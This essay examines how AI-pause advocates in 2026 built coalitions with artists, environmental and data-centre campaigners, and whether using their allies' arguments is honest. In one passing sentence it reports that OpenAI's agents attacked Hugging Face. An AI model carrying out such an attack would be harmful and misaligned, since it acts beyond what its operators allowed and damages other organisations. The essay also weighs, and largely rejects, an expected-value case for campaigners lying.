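The second complaint also shows that both sides have to tolerate claims they think are false. Pause advocates usually discuss allies' false claims as if only the allies needed indulgence. But a person who thinks language models are overpriced autocomplete has to listen while PauseAI tells the crowd something he believes is false, that these models may kill everyone.

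He would have a fair point about one detail of wording. PauseAI quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell in a press release as saying that, if companies build a superintelligence, "most experts" put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50%. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5 or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 38 and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Grace's team didn't ask what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, so their results don't refute Russell, but "most experts" was a confident phrase to use when experts are divided on the question.

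An advocate of letting each group speak for itself can tell both marchers that neither has to endorse the other's beliefs and that the same terms apply to each. If every member had to correct every claim it thought false, the illustrators would interrupt the speech about extinction, PauseAI would interrupt the one about water, and the march would stall outside OpenAI. The arrangement depends on both sides keeping to it, and the LessWrong writer thought that had not happened.

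After the march, about a dozen tables of people discussed their fears in a church hall. MIT Technology Review (2026) described them writing their names on stickers and introducing themselves awkwardly to their neighbours. At the LessWrong writer's table, three of the six people were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. The person who summarised the table's discussion for the room put extinction first in a long list, and so did the person who then summarised the summaries. The writer thought that giving extinction half the time would have represented his table fairly, but that he would have felt rude doing it. People at another table could agree only that users should be able to hide the AI button in apps like WhatsApp, which is an incompletely theorised agreement, but a very small one.

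### Who told the public what the march was for

The LessWrong writer said that he might feel better about attending if journalists reported that the march was about extinction, and worse if they reported that it was about billionaires. Press coverage is a reasonable test of Miller's safeguards, because most people who hear about a march never see any group's sign-up page.

By that test the results were poor for PauseAI, at least in outlets close to the other groups. Real Media's *Pull The Plug* reported that "a new people's movement" had joined forces with PauseAI to call for regulation, and discussed the march alongside polling on fairness and the energy needs of the AI industry. Rote Fahne News took its headline from Pull the Plug's name and listed the dangers as lost jobs, mass surveillance and military use. Campaign against Climate Change's *AI and datacentres* (2026) advertised the event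 as Pull the Plug's march, next to that weekend's days of action against data centres, and did not mention PauseAI in the listing. These are activist publications and may have focused on concerns they already had, but their readers learned little or nothing about what PauseAI wanted.

Transformer, a specialist publication on AI, explained both groups' positions. It also reported that the environment was one of the most prominent worries at the march, with people often mentioning data centres and water. MIT Technology Review quoted a marcher who thought it would be very hard for anyone to be totally against what they were marching for. This is a compliment to the organisers, but also a sign that they had asked people to agree to very little.

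PauseAI's preferred description of the march lasted longest in coverage that relied on its press release. Nine months later, Yeni Şafak reported that more than 300 people had marched in February to demand that company bosses back a pause. That sentence copies the opening of the release almost word for word, including the assumption that all 300 wanted this.

The message about extinction could get lost even in conversation. Extinction Rebellion's volunteer described a man in his thirties who began walking alongside the march and asked what her biggest fears about AI were. She thought first of warfare, surveillance, and powerful systems arriving faster than society could understand them. These seemed hard to explain to a stranger in the street, so she began with the energy and cooling water that data centres use, which were more tangible. The man turned out to be a lawyer worried about his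 own job. She hadn't quoted a false figure, and she had every right to speak for herself. But a passer-by who might have heard about extinction heard about energy and water instead, at a march whose largest sponsor by sign-ups, on Miller's account, was PauseAI.

Separate branding therefore protects some people from being misled better than others. It kept PauseAI honest with its recruits, who had read its demand before they registered, and it gave a careful journalist enough to describe both groups accurately. It did little for passers-by or for people who saw only a headline. A headline won't give both groups equal prominence, and "Pull the Plug" is a name that suits headlines very well but suggests something more drastic than citizens' assemblies.

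Organizers can lose control of a protest's message even without joining a coalition. One LessWrong commenter recalled that the most gifted speaker by far at a 2024 PauseAI protest outside OpenAI's offices condemned the AI companies over violence in Palestine.

### The rest of 2026

The later London marches each seem to have used only one of the two names. In September, campaigners gathered outside Downing Street after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) took its headline from that warning. Yeni Şafak named only PauseAI UK as the organiser of November's march, and its report also focused on extinction. This coverage was much closer to what the LessWrong writer had hoped for in February.

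That might mean that PauseAI gets its message across better by itself, or that the news had changed. By autumn OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, so reporters needed little prompting to cover the subject. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reported that volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of the resignation. The news seems to have brought in far more people than one joint march could have, although the march may have helped some of them know where to sign up.

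Pull The Plug called a second March Against the Machines for 5 December 2026, starting at the BBC. Its announcement, *Let People Control AI*, invites "any and all organisations" concerned about AI, which includes PauseAI, but doesn't name PauseAI or mention a pause. On the *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* form, supporters can join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, but people who fear extinction from AI would have to tick "other".

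The groups have also moved apart on tactics. In the autumn, according to Formosa Deportiva, activists from Pull the Plug got into a technology industry dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking, unfurled a banner and shouted until staff wrestled them out. Other AI campaigns have rejected this kind of direct action. A group that answers only for its own words would presumably say it answers only for its own actions too. But a picture of an ally being dragged out of a hotel reaches more people than a speech about water, and fewer people will check which organisation he belonged to.

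Yet the two groups' members may be coming to share more beliefs. One of the four people who planned the protest at the dinner was a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, who had joined Pull the Plug after growing increasingly alarmed about catastrophic risks over a summer. At the February march, the reporter from Transformer met a computing graduate who doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic but gave extinction as his main concern. An advocate who assumes that everyone in the other group believes the bottle claim and has no concern about extinction will be wrong about a fair number of them.

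PauseAI UK has since begun to build a coalition behind an AI Liability Bill, which would make developers liable for harm that their systems help cause. This is much closer to what Sunstein described, because a union or an environmental group can read the bill's clauses, support them for its own reasons, and know exactly what it has agreed to.

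## The case for using whatever arguments move the public

A bill that each ally can read clause by clause suits trade unions and lawyers, but it won't draw crowds to a protest. Some pause supporters think that only a mass movement can stop the AI companies, and that nobody has ever built one through careful reasoning. They conclude that advocates should worry less about recruiting people with arguments other than the ones they find best. None of these writers recommends lying, and most of them allow less than their critics fear.

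### Emotion and error

In spring 2024 Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum why he campaigned with PauseAI. He wanted pause supporters to "become the Sugar Lobby", presumably a reference to the American sugar growers whose lobbying has protected them from cheap imports for decades. He made his least careful remarks in the comments, while arguing with a forum member called L Rudolf L.

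Rudolf defended strict epistemic norms, meaning high standards for what people claim and how well they support it. He thought people overrated what populist activism had done for complicated problems. His example was environmentalism. The science was fairly simple, the need was clear and the movement had won a great deal, yet he was quite unsure whether it had done more good than harm. He thought a more thoughtful conversation about AI would make the right policy, whatever it was, more likely to win. He wanted people to fight "Moloch", the rationalists' name for competition that makes everyone give up what they value, rather than sacrifice their reasoning to it for "+30% social clout". He admitted that this was partly a matter of taste.

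Miller called this probably the best argument against PauseAI. He agreed that, among humans, the ends generally don't justify the means, but he accused Rudolf of status-quo bias because he thought the present course was riskier than a populist movement. He countered the example of environmentalism with the abolitionists, the suffragettes, the civil rights movement, gay pride and "the American XL Bully", a dog breed that Britain had recently banned after public alarm. He also thought AI was an easier subject than climate change, because the policy is in PauseAI's name, most people need only grasp that making something smarter than yourself is dangerous, and nobody has to make large sacrifices.

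He distinguished between the honesty of the leaders and that of the movement. He thought leaders could stay honest, because most people don't mind hearing that a speaker cares mainly about extinction but wants to work with artists who have lost commissions. He was less sure that only emotional appeals persuade large numbers of people. He pointed out that advertisers don't reason with their customers, and he couldn't think of a successful political campaign built on nuanced policy arguments. He added that experts had made thoughtful arguments about pandemics for years before Covid, and governments had done little. He thought an "emotional, epistemically questionable mass movement" for pandemic preparedness would probably have been very helpful.

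He may be right about pandemics, but the phrase covers two different faults. Frightened people demanding stockpiles of masks would have helped even if few of them could explain how a virus spreads. In 2020 some people in Britain set fire to 5G phone masts because they thought the masts were causing Covid. They were just as frightened, but they were wrong about the cause, so they attacked the wrong thing. Similarly, an ally who exaggerates how soon dangerous AI will arrive still wants it stopped, while one who thinks the problem is AI's water use wants better cooling.

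Miller's examples also do not show that movements need errors. One of the abolitionists' most effective images, a diagram of captives packed into the slave ship *Brookes*, horrified people even though it showed fewer captives than the ship had carried on some voyages. *Notes from the other existential risk*, which draws lessons from climate campaigning, partly supports Miller. It acknowledges that advocates who spent years making better graphs had mistaken facts for persuasion, but it says they had mistaken fear for persuasion too.

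In 2025, a commenter made a case similar to Miller's under *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a LessWrong post by Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark had divided the community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race. When another reader objected that this was polarising, the commenter replied that getting what you want sometimes means fighting other people for it or shaming them. The commenter thought the norms that make LessWrong pleasant and truth-seeking aren't always the ones most likely to keep families alive.

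This allows an advocate to be rude, partisan and repetitive, but it doesn't give her permission to make things up. The commenter had just insisted on making people understand a distinction that vague language hides. Elsewhere in the thread, someone listed clearly good things that the public had opposed, including the smallpox vaccine, seat belts and microwave ovens. An advocate who relies on public feeling has to hope that the public is right this time.

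Miller warned in his post that people who support PauseAI today may release a force they can't control tomorrow. Rudolf made the same point about effective altruists' habit of backing something while it looks useful and planning to withdraw later. Some support, he wrote, makes the thing grow until nobody can contain it. One reader replied that people who tried to hold so much ambiguity in mind would end up doing nothing. Miller took comfort that a pause is "a big and stable enough target" and answers most people's concerns about AI, so even a crowd that misunderstood the problem would keep pushing in the right direction. That reasoning holds much better for someone who fears losing her job to AI than for someone who worries about its water use.

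### True arguments chosen for the listener

In the spring of 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued for broader appeals, citing the turnout at a March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. The protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, with signs that only insiders would understand. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

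John Sherman, the podcaster who interviewed the Texas farmer about dry wells, told the magazine that extinction was his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The essay imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about his employer's new AI policies, a developer is building a data centre behind the local school, and a daughter wants to leave college for a construction job. Sherman would eagerly take up all of these concerns.

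None of this requires a false statement. The family's worries are all about real things, and an advocate who expects AI to take office jobs can honestly discuss the father's job. Sherman got into trouble for extreme language rather than false claims. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling listeners that the proper reaction was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

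Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are "symptoms", and that the underlying problem is a set of billionaire investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. A writer who worked on solar geoengineering made a similar argument in a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought it hardly mattered politically whether AI was a "stochastic parrot" or on the verge of superintelligence, because either way a few companies were imposing the danger on everyone else without asking. He argued that people worried about bias and people worried about extinction should work together to slow the research, reduce hype and get the public to scrutinise the companies. He said a smaller and poorer coalition had held back geoengineering for at least a decade.

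He believed all this, so he was being honest. Whether a pause advocate can honestly repeat it depends on what she thinks the danger is. Suppose a publicly owned laboratory, fully answerable to an elected parliament, built a system that outmatched people, and nobody knew how to make it do as they wished. If she thinks that system would be about as deadly as one built by unaccountable billionaires, then in her view the billionaires aren't the underlying problem. She can still say that they may make the danger worse, since they are in a hurry and nobody can stop them, but she would mislead people if she told them that reining in the billionaires would be enough.

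A comment under the 2023 essay quoted the objection that coalitions teach people to keep quiet about whatever their allies would find weird. A reply called this a real drawback but pointed out that allies also know things. The essay's writer admitted that the work might sometimes feel like "losing sight of the prize". Anton Leicht, a commentator who opposes a popular movement for AI safety, told Transformer much the same, as a reason not to start such a movement.

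### Stigma

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, relied on emotion more openly than anyone else in this debate. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), his entry in a contest about when human-level AI would arrive, he argued that most forecasters considered how hard the research was but took the supply of money and talent for granted. He expected public anger to cut off that supply.

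He named three likely triggers. The first was unemployment, because laid-off lawyers, accountants and journalists would have the education and spare time to organise. The second was sex, since companies would sell chatbots and robots that many people find disgusting. The third was violence, as terrorists and stalkers learned to use drones that recognise faces. People who had grown up with *The Terminator* already had some fear of AI, and these triggers would only have to attach it to real products.

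The anger would then spread by what he called moral contagion. People would treat working on AI as they treat arms dealing. Researchers would leave for other well-paid programming jobs that did not estrange them from their parents. Investors would sell shares in any large company that owned an AI laboratory, and lawyers, banks, caterers and landlords would turn the laboratories away. Laws would come last and would work because people already agreed with them. He cited the bans on chemical weapons after the First World War and on human cloning in the 1990s.

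In the essay he said he was taking no position on whether such a backlash would be good, but he has since taken one in a LessWrong post titled *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI*. In the discussion of that post, he said he wanted to stigmatise only people trying to build a "Sand God", and wished for better terms to distinguish them from makers of safe, narrow tools.

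Stigma requires no false claims, so it fairly easily meets the honesty norms. It is harder to defend as fair, because his version extends to the janitor and the researcher's children. It may also focus on the wrong risks. One reader of the 2023 essay thought the anger would come from misuse of narrow AI, when most of the danger lay elsewhere. A country could ban sexbots and leave the largest training runs alone. Another reader doubted that ostracism would work on people whose friends were nearly all AI developers, and preferred boycotts.

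The later post, aimed at conservatives, listed ways liberals could use AI against them. One reply asked what would stop liberals from reading the list and deciding to build what it described. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* raises a more general worry that enmity around AI can lead to conflict, and conflict to catastrophe, though it concedes that any one statement's contribution is hard to judge. A campaign that needs Washington and Beijing to sign the same treaty has some reason to care about this risk.

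The most militant commenter on the 2023 essay, havequick, wanted pause supporters to stop "torturing" themselves with scruples and complained that the other side had none. Yet havequick also wrote that "contorting truth" to steer public opinion leads to far worse results than telling the truth. havequick wanted the public to be much angrier, but thought an accurate description of the companies' goals would be enough, since OpenAI openly promised on its website to build systems that would outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

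### Arguing from premises one does not hold

In a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew McRedmond proposed that pause advocates frame AI as a climate problem. He cited a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the most advanced AI models could use about 5% of American electricity by 2026, 20% by 2028 and the equivalent of all of it by 2030. Clean power couldn't grow that fast, he argued, so the companies would burn fossil fuels. Climate groups already had members, lobbyists and experience campaigning against polluting industries. He argued that the climate framing would let advocates win support from the public and politicians for limits on large training runs without first persuading them that AI will transform the world.

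He saw one risk, that climate groups might settle for more solar panels, and thought it manageable, but his readers saw others. One feared that climate groups would feel used. Another, who knew climate policy, thought the strategy would make AI a partisan issue in the US. This reader also thought the argument was "transparently" weak, because the industry could answer that advanced AI would speed up clean technology so much that even a decade of doubled emissions would be worth it. The same reader thought the argument would matter only if AI did use that much electricity, and that governments would then see so large a prize in AI that they would brush climate activists aside.

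In response to the point about clean technology, McRedmond agreed that higher emissions would be acceptable if they led to a superintelligence that did what people wanted. He opposed the training runs because he thought they might kill everyone, in which case the emissions wouldn't be justified either. So he believed the emissions were real but not a good enough reason to stop, though he wanted other people to think they were reason enough.

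The philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of "public reason" concerns how citizens with different religions and moralities can justify laws to one another, described a practice he called reasoning from conjecture. A speaker argues from what she takes to be someone else's basic beliefs and tries to show him that he can accept a political position on his own terms. An atheist might tell a congregation that people who think God made human beings in his image have reason to object when a company sets out to build their replacement. Rawls held that the speaker must openly say she doesn't hold the premises she is arguing from and explain why she is using them, because otherwise she is manipulating her listeners.

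The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman argues that sincerity requires a citizen who argues for a law in public to believe that the reasons she gives justify it, though they need not be the reasons that move her. One ground for this rule is that people learn from public argument partly by testing each other's reasons, and they learn little from someone who offers reasons she thinks are bad. He also argues that conjecture is not insincere as long as the speaker discloses what she is doing.

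Sherman's side roads pass this test if he thinks a threat to people's jobs is reason enough to rein in the companies, even though he worries more about extinction. McRedmond's plan fails as he described it, because by his own account emissions alone don't justify stopping. He could fix it in one sentence by saying that he mainly fears losing control of these systems and that the emissions make a bad gamble worse, but that would reveal the belief he had hoped to avoid discussing.

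Rawls was thinking of religious and moral doctrines, and his condition works less well for factual claims. The atheist loses nothing by admitting that she doesn't believe in God, and the congregation may even like her for it. But if an advocate tells a meeting "I don't think each prompt uses a bottle of water, but suppose it does," someone will ask why she doesn't think so. Her answer will correct the claim, so she can no longer use it to win votes.

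Conjecture is more useful where the facts are unsettled. Suppose someone thinks AI progress will soon stall. A pause advocate could tell him that, if he is right, a ban on superintelligence would forbid only something the companies would have failed to build anyway. He might object that enforcing the ban would still cost money, but she has told him what she thinks, and he can judge the argument for himself.

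### If extinction is likely, why not lie?

Nobody in these exchanges argues for stating falsehoods, but with stakes this high, a useful lie seems justified by its expected benefit. If, to use invented numbers, including the bottle claim in a leaflet raised the chance of a pause by a hundredth of a percentage point, and a pause cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, the claim would save 80,000 of the world's eight billion people on average, and few people would let that many die to keep a leaflet accurate.

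The same multiplication applies if the lie backfires. If a journalist exposes it and the scandal lowers the chance of a pause by 0.03 percentage points, the expected loss is 240,000 lives. On those figures, the lie is worth telling only if the chance of it staying hidden is above 75%. High stakes enlarge the lie's possible benefits and harms alike, so they can't settle whether it will help or hurt. But for someone who counts only consequences, they do make the ordinary wrongness of lying too small to decide the matter. Her decision then depends on her guess about whether the lie will be exposed, and she wants to conclude that it is worth telling.

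The argument also hardly depends on extinction being likely. If a pause would cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the leaflet still saves 800 lives on average. Anyone who sees a small chance of a very large catastrophe can justify a small lie in this way, including many people who want AI to go faster. Since about 60 million people die each year, someone who believes that advanced AI would soon cure most diseases can reckon that a ten-year pause would cause hundreds of millions of deaths. Someone else may believe that a pause would hand the world to a dictatorship. By the pause advocate's reasoning, both should lie to prevent a pause.

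Opponents of a pause are also better placed to lie. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. An advocate might answer that such people will lie anyway, as havequick thought they already did, and that her restraint won't stop them. It probably won't, but lying too would draw her into a contest that favours the side with more money.

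The usual example of a justified lie, which Yudkowsky accepts, is lying to a murderer about people hidden in an attic. That lie only has to be told once. A lie about water would deceive the people the campaign says it is protecting, whose agreement it wants. The commenter who thought LessWrong's norms did not suit every fight added a footnote condemning people in AI safety who would expose others to extreme risks "without their consent", based on a naive calculation made on their behalf. The footnote is about building dangerous machines, but deceiving voters for their own good also replaces their consent with someone else's calculation.

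A pause would also have to last until somebody learns how to control these systems. That could take many years, during which the companies would have the money and motive to discredit the reasons for the pause. If a false claim had a 20% chance of being discredited each year, it would have an 80% chance of surviving a one-year campaign but only about an 11% chance of surviving ten years of a treaty.

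Greg Colbourn, a pause supporter who joined the exchange between Miller and Rudolf, asked "What if we don't have very long?" This is a good reply to Rudolf's hope that a more reasonable conversation will eventually produce the right answer, but a weaker reply to the problem of keeping a pause in place. If timelines are short, governments would have to start the pause sooner but keep it going for just as long, with voters asking every year why it was still there.

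## Whether supporters of a pause must share the reasons for it

Pause advocates disagree about how much their allies' reasons matter, even when all of those reasons are true. Voters will find it easier to defend a pause year after year if they know what it is for. But advocates have to win the pause first, and a vote counts the same whether the voter is angry about electricity bills or afraid of extinction.

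### Policies that are hard to justify any other way

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK took the view that supporters need not share the same reasons in a post of 4 February 2026 (in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*) announcing the London march with Pull the Plug. In the discussion on LessWrong, he said that most of the people he had asked wanted to use the many other worries about AI as a "force multiplier" for demands that everyone shared. One reader said they wouldn't generally endorse this, at least without knowing how the coalition would work.

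The reader thought the main obstacle was that people don't understand the situation. They would have to understand that AI models keep getting more capable, and that the companies are aiming for systems far beyond any human, partly by having AI improve itself. They would also have to understand that nobody has a science for controlling the goals of such systems, and that competition between companies and countries makes an international agreement necessary. The reader found these points hard to keep in mind, since even people who worked at AI companies tended to go back to picturing a much more competent chatbot during conversations. Talking about present harms seemed to the reader more distracting than helpful unless it led back to the problem of control.

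Understanding matters so much on this view because the policies are drastic. The reader's examples were a ban on private individuals owning more than eight GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) and an international pause negotiated with China. An illustrator who wants payment for copied work has no reason to care how many GPUs other people own, and she would find a treaty with China a strange way to get paid. The reader conceded that the case for allies with other reasons would be stronger if good, politically feasible policies already existed and only needed a bigger coalition to pass.

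A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a related problem with PauseAI's search for partners. There are so many possible AI policies that a coalition of artists, environmentalists and critics of biased algorithms may well settle on one that does little to prevent extinction. For example, artists might win a rule that companies must pay for the work they train on. The largest companies can afford to pay, and the commenter noted that they were already negotiating such deals, but a small research group that publishes its models might have to close. A pause advocate might not mind losing the small group, since fewer developers could make it easier to agree to stop. But the rule would give the artists what they wanted while the largest models kept growing.

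Another of Miller's readers feared a "conflationary alliance", a term the AI researcher Andrew Critch coined in a 2023 essay about the word "consciousness". Critch had asked about thirty people what they meant by the word, and their answers included introspection, the experience of pleasure and pain, and being awake. They could all agree that consciousness was precious because each of them was thinking of something different. Critch argued that the members of such an alliance have a motive to keep the word vague, because insisting on a definition would reveal how little they agree on.

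PauseAI and the Extinction Rebellion volunteer on the London march already meant different things by "pause", though both could chant it honestly. The difference would become clear when a government offered one side what it wanted and that side stopped marching. Allies can protect themselves by writing down what they want stopped and what would have to happen before it started again.

### The hope that people move on to the larger risk

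Supporters of broad alliances usually argue that numbers strengthen shared demands and that people who join for one reason later accept others. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to expect the second. It argues that people concerned with AI ethics and people concerned with safety could form a united front, because the safety camp increasingly recognises social problems it used to play down.

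The essay in Transformer on appealing to ordinary people discusses an attack that AI safety insiders condemned and some of the wider public celebrated. It suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable because the movement had sounded the alarm before it built a coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action.

In another LessWrong discussion, someone who found dire warnings exhausting proposed that activists begin with jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power, which people can already see. Listeners might then become willing to hear about extinction, and they would have some momentum behind them. The same person expected blank stares if an activist began with software that could take the planet apart.

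A PauseAI member replied that they had once held this view but changed their mind after about a year of soul-searching at the international organisation. They had expected recruits to behave like people who become vegan for the environment and later accept the moral argument about animals. But recruiting people on other grounds was harder than they had expected. The organisers of a Facebook group called "Artists Against Generative AI", with about 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. A few media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The member still didn't know why these efforts failed, but had concluded that success would have pointed the movement in the wrong direction.

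PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind is an example of what the member now prefers. The protest was about a narrow issue, the company's breach of commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The member doubted that those commitments would decide whether anyone survives. But the breach was clear and current, so PauseAI used it to attract news coverage, and its signs, speeches and comic sketch all presented extinction as a main reason to care.

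A few posts and press campaigns are weak evidence that artists can't be won over, and many people later joined the February march through Pull the Plug. Few others have tried to recruit artists. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* claims that almost no major AI safety organisation has worked on coalitions or activism, and that PauseAI was until recently the only exception its writer knew of.

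The vegan comparison may also be misleading. Someone who gave up meat for the climate is already doing what animal advocates ask, so their argument requires no further change from her and makes her feel better about her diet. An artist who has joined a copyright campaign isn't yet doing anything PauseAI asks for. The comparison would fit better if the ally and the advocate wanted the same thing, as they nearly do when the ally wants AI development stopped because she expects to lose her job to it.

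### What the data-centre campaign asks for

The campaign against data centres in the United States is a better test because it has grown very large for reasons other than extinction. In December 2025 more than 200 groups led by the environmental organisation Food & Water Watch asked Congress for a national moratorium because of electricity bills and the climate crisis. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, was the first lawmaker to back them, according to a news report republished by his Senate office. By February he was boasting that nobody now saw the idea as "radical, fringe and Luddite". In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act.

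In June the number of signatories more than doubled. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) announced a letter to Congress from more than 520 organisations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. The groups launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition the same day. Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026) quotes their reasons, which do not include extinction. The groups wrote that data centres increase energy demand, burn more fossil fuel, strain water supplies and raise electricity prices, and that this compounds AI's other effects, including lost jobs and economic concentration.

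Some members' reasons fit poorly with the case for a pause. OtherWords' *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together*, an article supporting the new coalition, warns that a massive "AI bubble" could bring down the whole system when it bursts. Someone who supports a moratorium to limit the damage from a bubble has less reason to support it after a crash. A pause advocate would still want the moratorium, because somebody could buy the computers cheaply and continue developing AI.

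The table compares the two data-centre proposals with two later ones that target AI development itself.

| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the stop | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from 520 groups, June 2026 | Approval and construction of new data centres | Regulations that protect communities, families, the environment and health | Energy, water, prices, jobs |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Construction of new AI data centres | National safeguards for workers, consumers, communities, privacy, civil rights and the environment | Power, water, climate |
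| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI for a time | For the temporary part, a working federal regulator with clear rules and model reviews | Loss of control, extinction |
| Lawsuit in San Francisco, November 2026 | New models from five companies | Guardrails on the technology | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, loss of control, extinction |

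If Congress passed either of the first two, a company could still train its largest model yet in existing buildings, even by taking computers away from paying customers. Congress could also meet every condition for lifting the moratorium, with clean power, fair bills and strong privacy law, while nobody had any idea how to control a superhuman system. None of this is dishonest, because the groups came together to protect people who live near data centres, and their demand would do that.

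The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes much closer to what pause advocates want, but it differs from PauseAI's demand. Its pause would end once an American agency was operating, whether or not any other country had stopped. Bernie Sanders said in a statement from his Senate office that he wanted to ban systems that humanity can't fully control "at home and around the world", but Congress alone can't ban them in other countries.

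### What local victories are worth

In September 2025 Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, found Americans almost evenly divided about having a data centre nearby, with 42% opposed. By June 2026 a majority of registered voters opposed one in their area, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. That month residents of Monterey Park, California, and Seattle were blocking projects. In Festus, Missouri, citizens had tried to remove the mayor and three councillors who voted for a data centre, and the city council refused to honour the recall. Nearly all of the November 2026 votes also went against data centres.

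Masley argues that people who oppose data centres mostly mean what they say. In a later Heatmap poll that let respondents explain their opposition in their own words, very few gave a reason from the AI safety worldview. Masley still regards opponents as potential allies, but he doubts that their views of data centres reveal much about their views of advanced AI, or that the backlash will become concerned with AI safety by itself. Leaders of the campaign against data centres describe the opposition in much the same way. Jim Walsh, policy director of Food & Water Watch, told Truthout (*As Towns and Cities Fight Off Data Centers*) that communities had recognised that a few rich technology companies were exploiting essential resources and pushing the costs onto the public.

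Masley also doubts that the victories slow AI much. Data centres for training mainly need power and empty land, which the United States has in abundance. When one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it, and he has the impression that the big companies mostly don't bother to fight the rejection. He cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, that a state's one-year ban on data centres delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even on the generous assumption that companies build none of the blocked centres elsewhere.

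Such a ban would delay the companies by five to ten hours, or roughly a thousandth of a year's progress. If all 50 states passed one and the delays added up, the total would be between ten days and three weeks. This estimate is crude, because a ban in Virginia, which has a huge concentration of data centres, would matter far more than one in Vermont, and a shortage that lasted several years might slow research more each year. Still, a pause advocate who hopes for a halt of several years would need a great many such bans to get a month's delay.

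Local restrictions may also affect the wrong part of the industry. Masley says that companies do their most advanced training at perhaps a dozen sites, and he knows of no successful block on any of them. Most new data centres would serve customers. Without them, AI would be slower, more expensive and less available, and the public would have less first-hand experience of what the models can do, while the training runs he worries about continued. Smaller, scattered data centres would also be harder to monitor than a few giant ones, which would make a pause harder for governments to enforce.

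He also worries about how voters will judge politicians. He imagines one candidate who wants heavy regulation of AI companies to prevent catastrophe, and another who wants to ban data centres. He suspects voters would see the second as tougher. A politician who has backed a moratorium can say they have done something about AI, and the next person to propose rules for the models seems to be asking for a second, unnecessary bill. He admits he doesn't know whether this will happen.

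Events in 2026 have so far given this fear little support, at least among leading politicians. Sanders announced the data-centre bill in March and the superintelligence bill six months later, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Food & Water Watch, a key backer of the first bill, campaigned for the second, so the first did not satisfy their demand for action on AI. But Sanders had already warned publicly about extinction, whereas a councillor who has just voted against a data centre may think her work is done. Masley's worry is mostly about politicians like her, and nobody seems to have counted them.

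His exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls follows from his other points. Under a national ban, companies could not move to a neighbouring state, and export controls would keep the chips they could no longer install from helping Chinese developers catch up. The March bill covers the moratorium. A voter who cares about her electricity costs has no particular reason to ask for export controls, so pause advocates would probably have to make that part of the argument themselves.

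### An environmental group takes up extinction

Sanders and Casar unveiled the superintelligence bill on 3 September 2026, according to Euronews' *A gamble with our lives* (2026). Soon afterwards Food & Water Watch asked its supporters to write to Congress in favour of it. The request, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not discuss water, and its opening is very close to what a pause group would write. It tells readers that top AI scientists see a greater than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and it calls for brakes on advanced AI until there are sufficient safety mechanisms.

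The draft letter does mention data centres, but it uses the local damage they cause as evidence that nobody should trust the companies with something worse. It quotes Anthropic's alignment science lead, who gave the 10% figure, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei on losing control and on the speed of progress. It then describes them as "the exact same people" who have ruined communities with dirty data centres and fought the laws that might restrain them. This links the two concerns honestly, and a pause advocate who agreed about the damage could use it word for word.

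Food & Water Watch has not simply changed causes. On 13 November two of its staff, Schlosberg and Jones (2026), warned in *It’s Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* that companies like Anthropic threaten "our economy, democracy, and our planet". "Planet" could mean the climate or everyone who lives on Earth. The group filed the post under "Data Centers". At the end of the month DiFelice (2026) summed up the group's work on AI in *Food & Water Watch’s Promise to You* as advocating a moratorium on data centres and refusing to use generative AI in its own material. PauseAI, which translates its website with AI, would not make the second promise.

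Other campaigners made a similar move at about the same time. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group known for opposing AI in surveillance and warfare, published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) on 14 September. Its director, Evan Greer, said that nobody can really trust anything the billionaires say, but that people should believe them when they call the technology dangerous. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, had proposed a federal regulator for AI in July. Common Dreams reported that after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, El-Sayed said his plan didn't go far enough and backed a pause.

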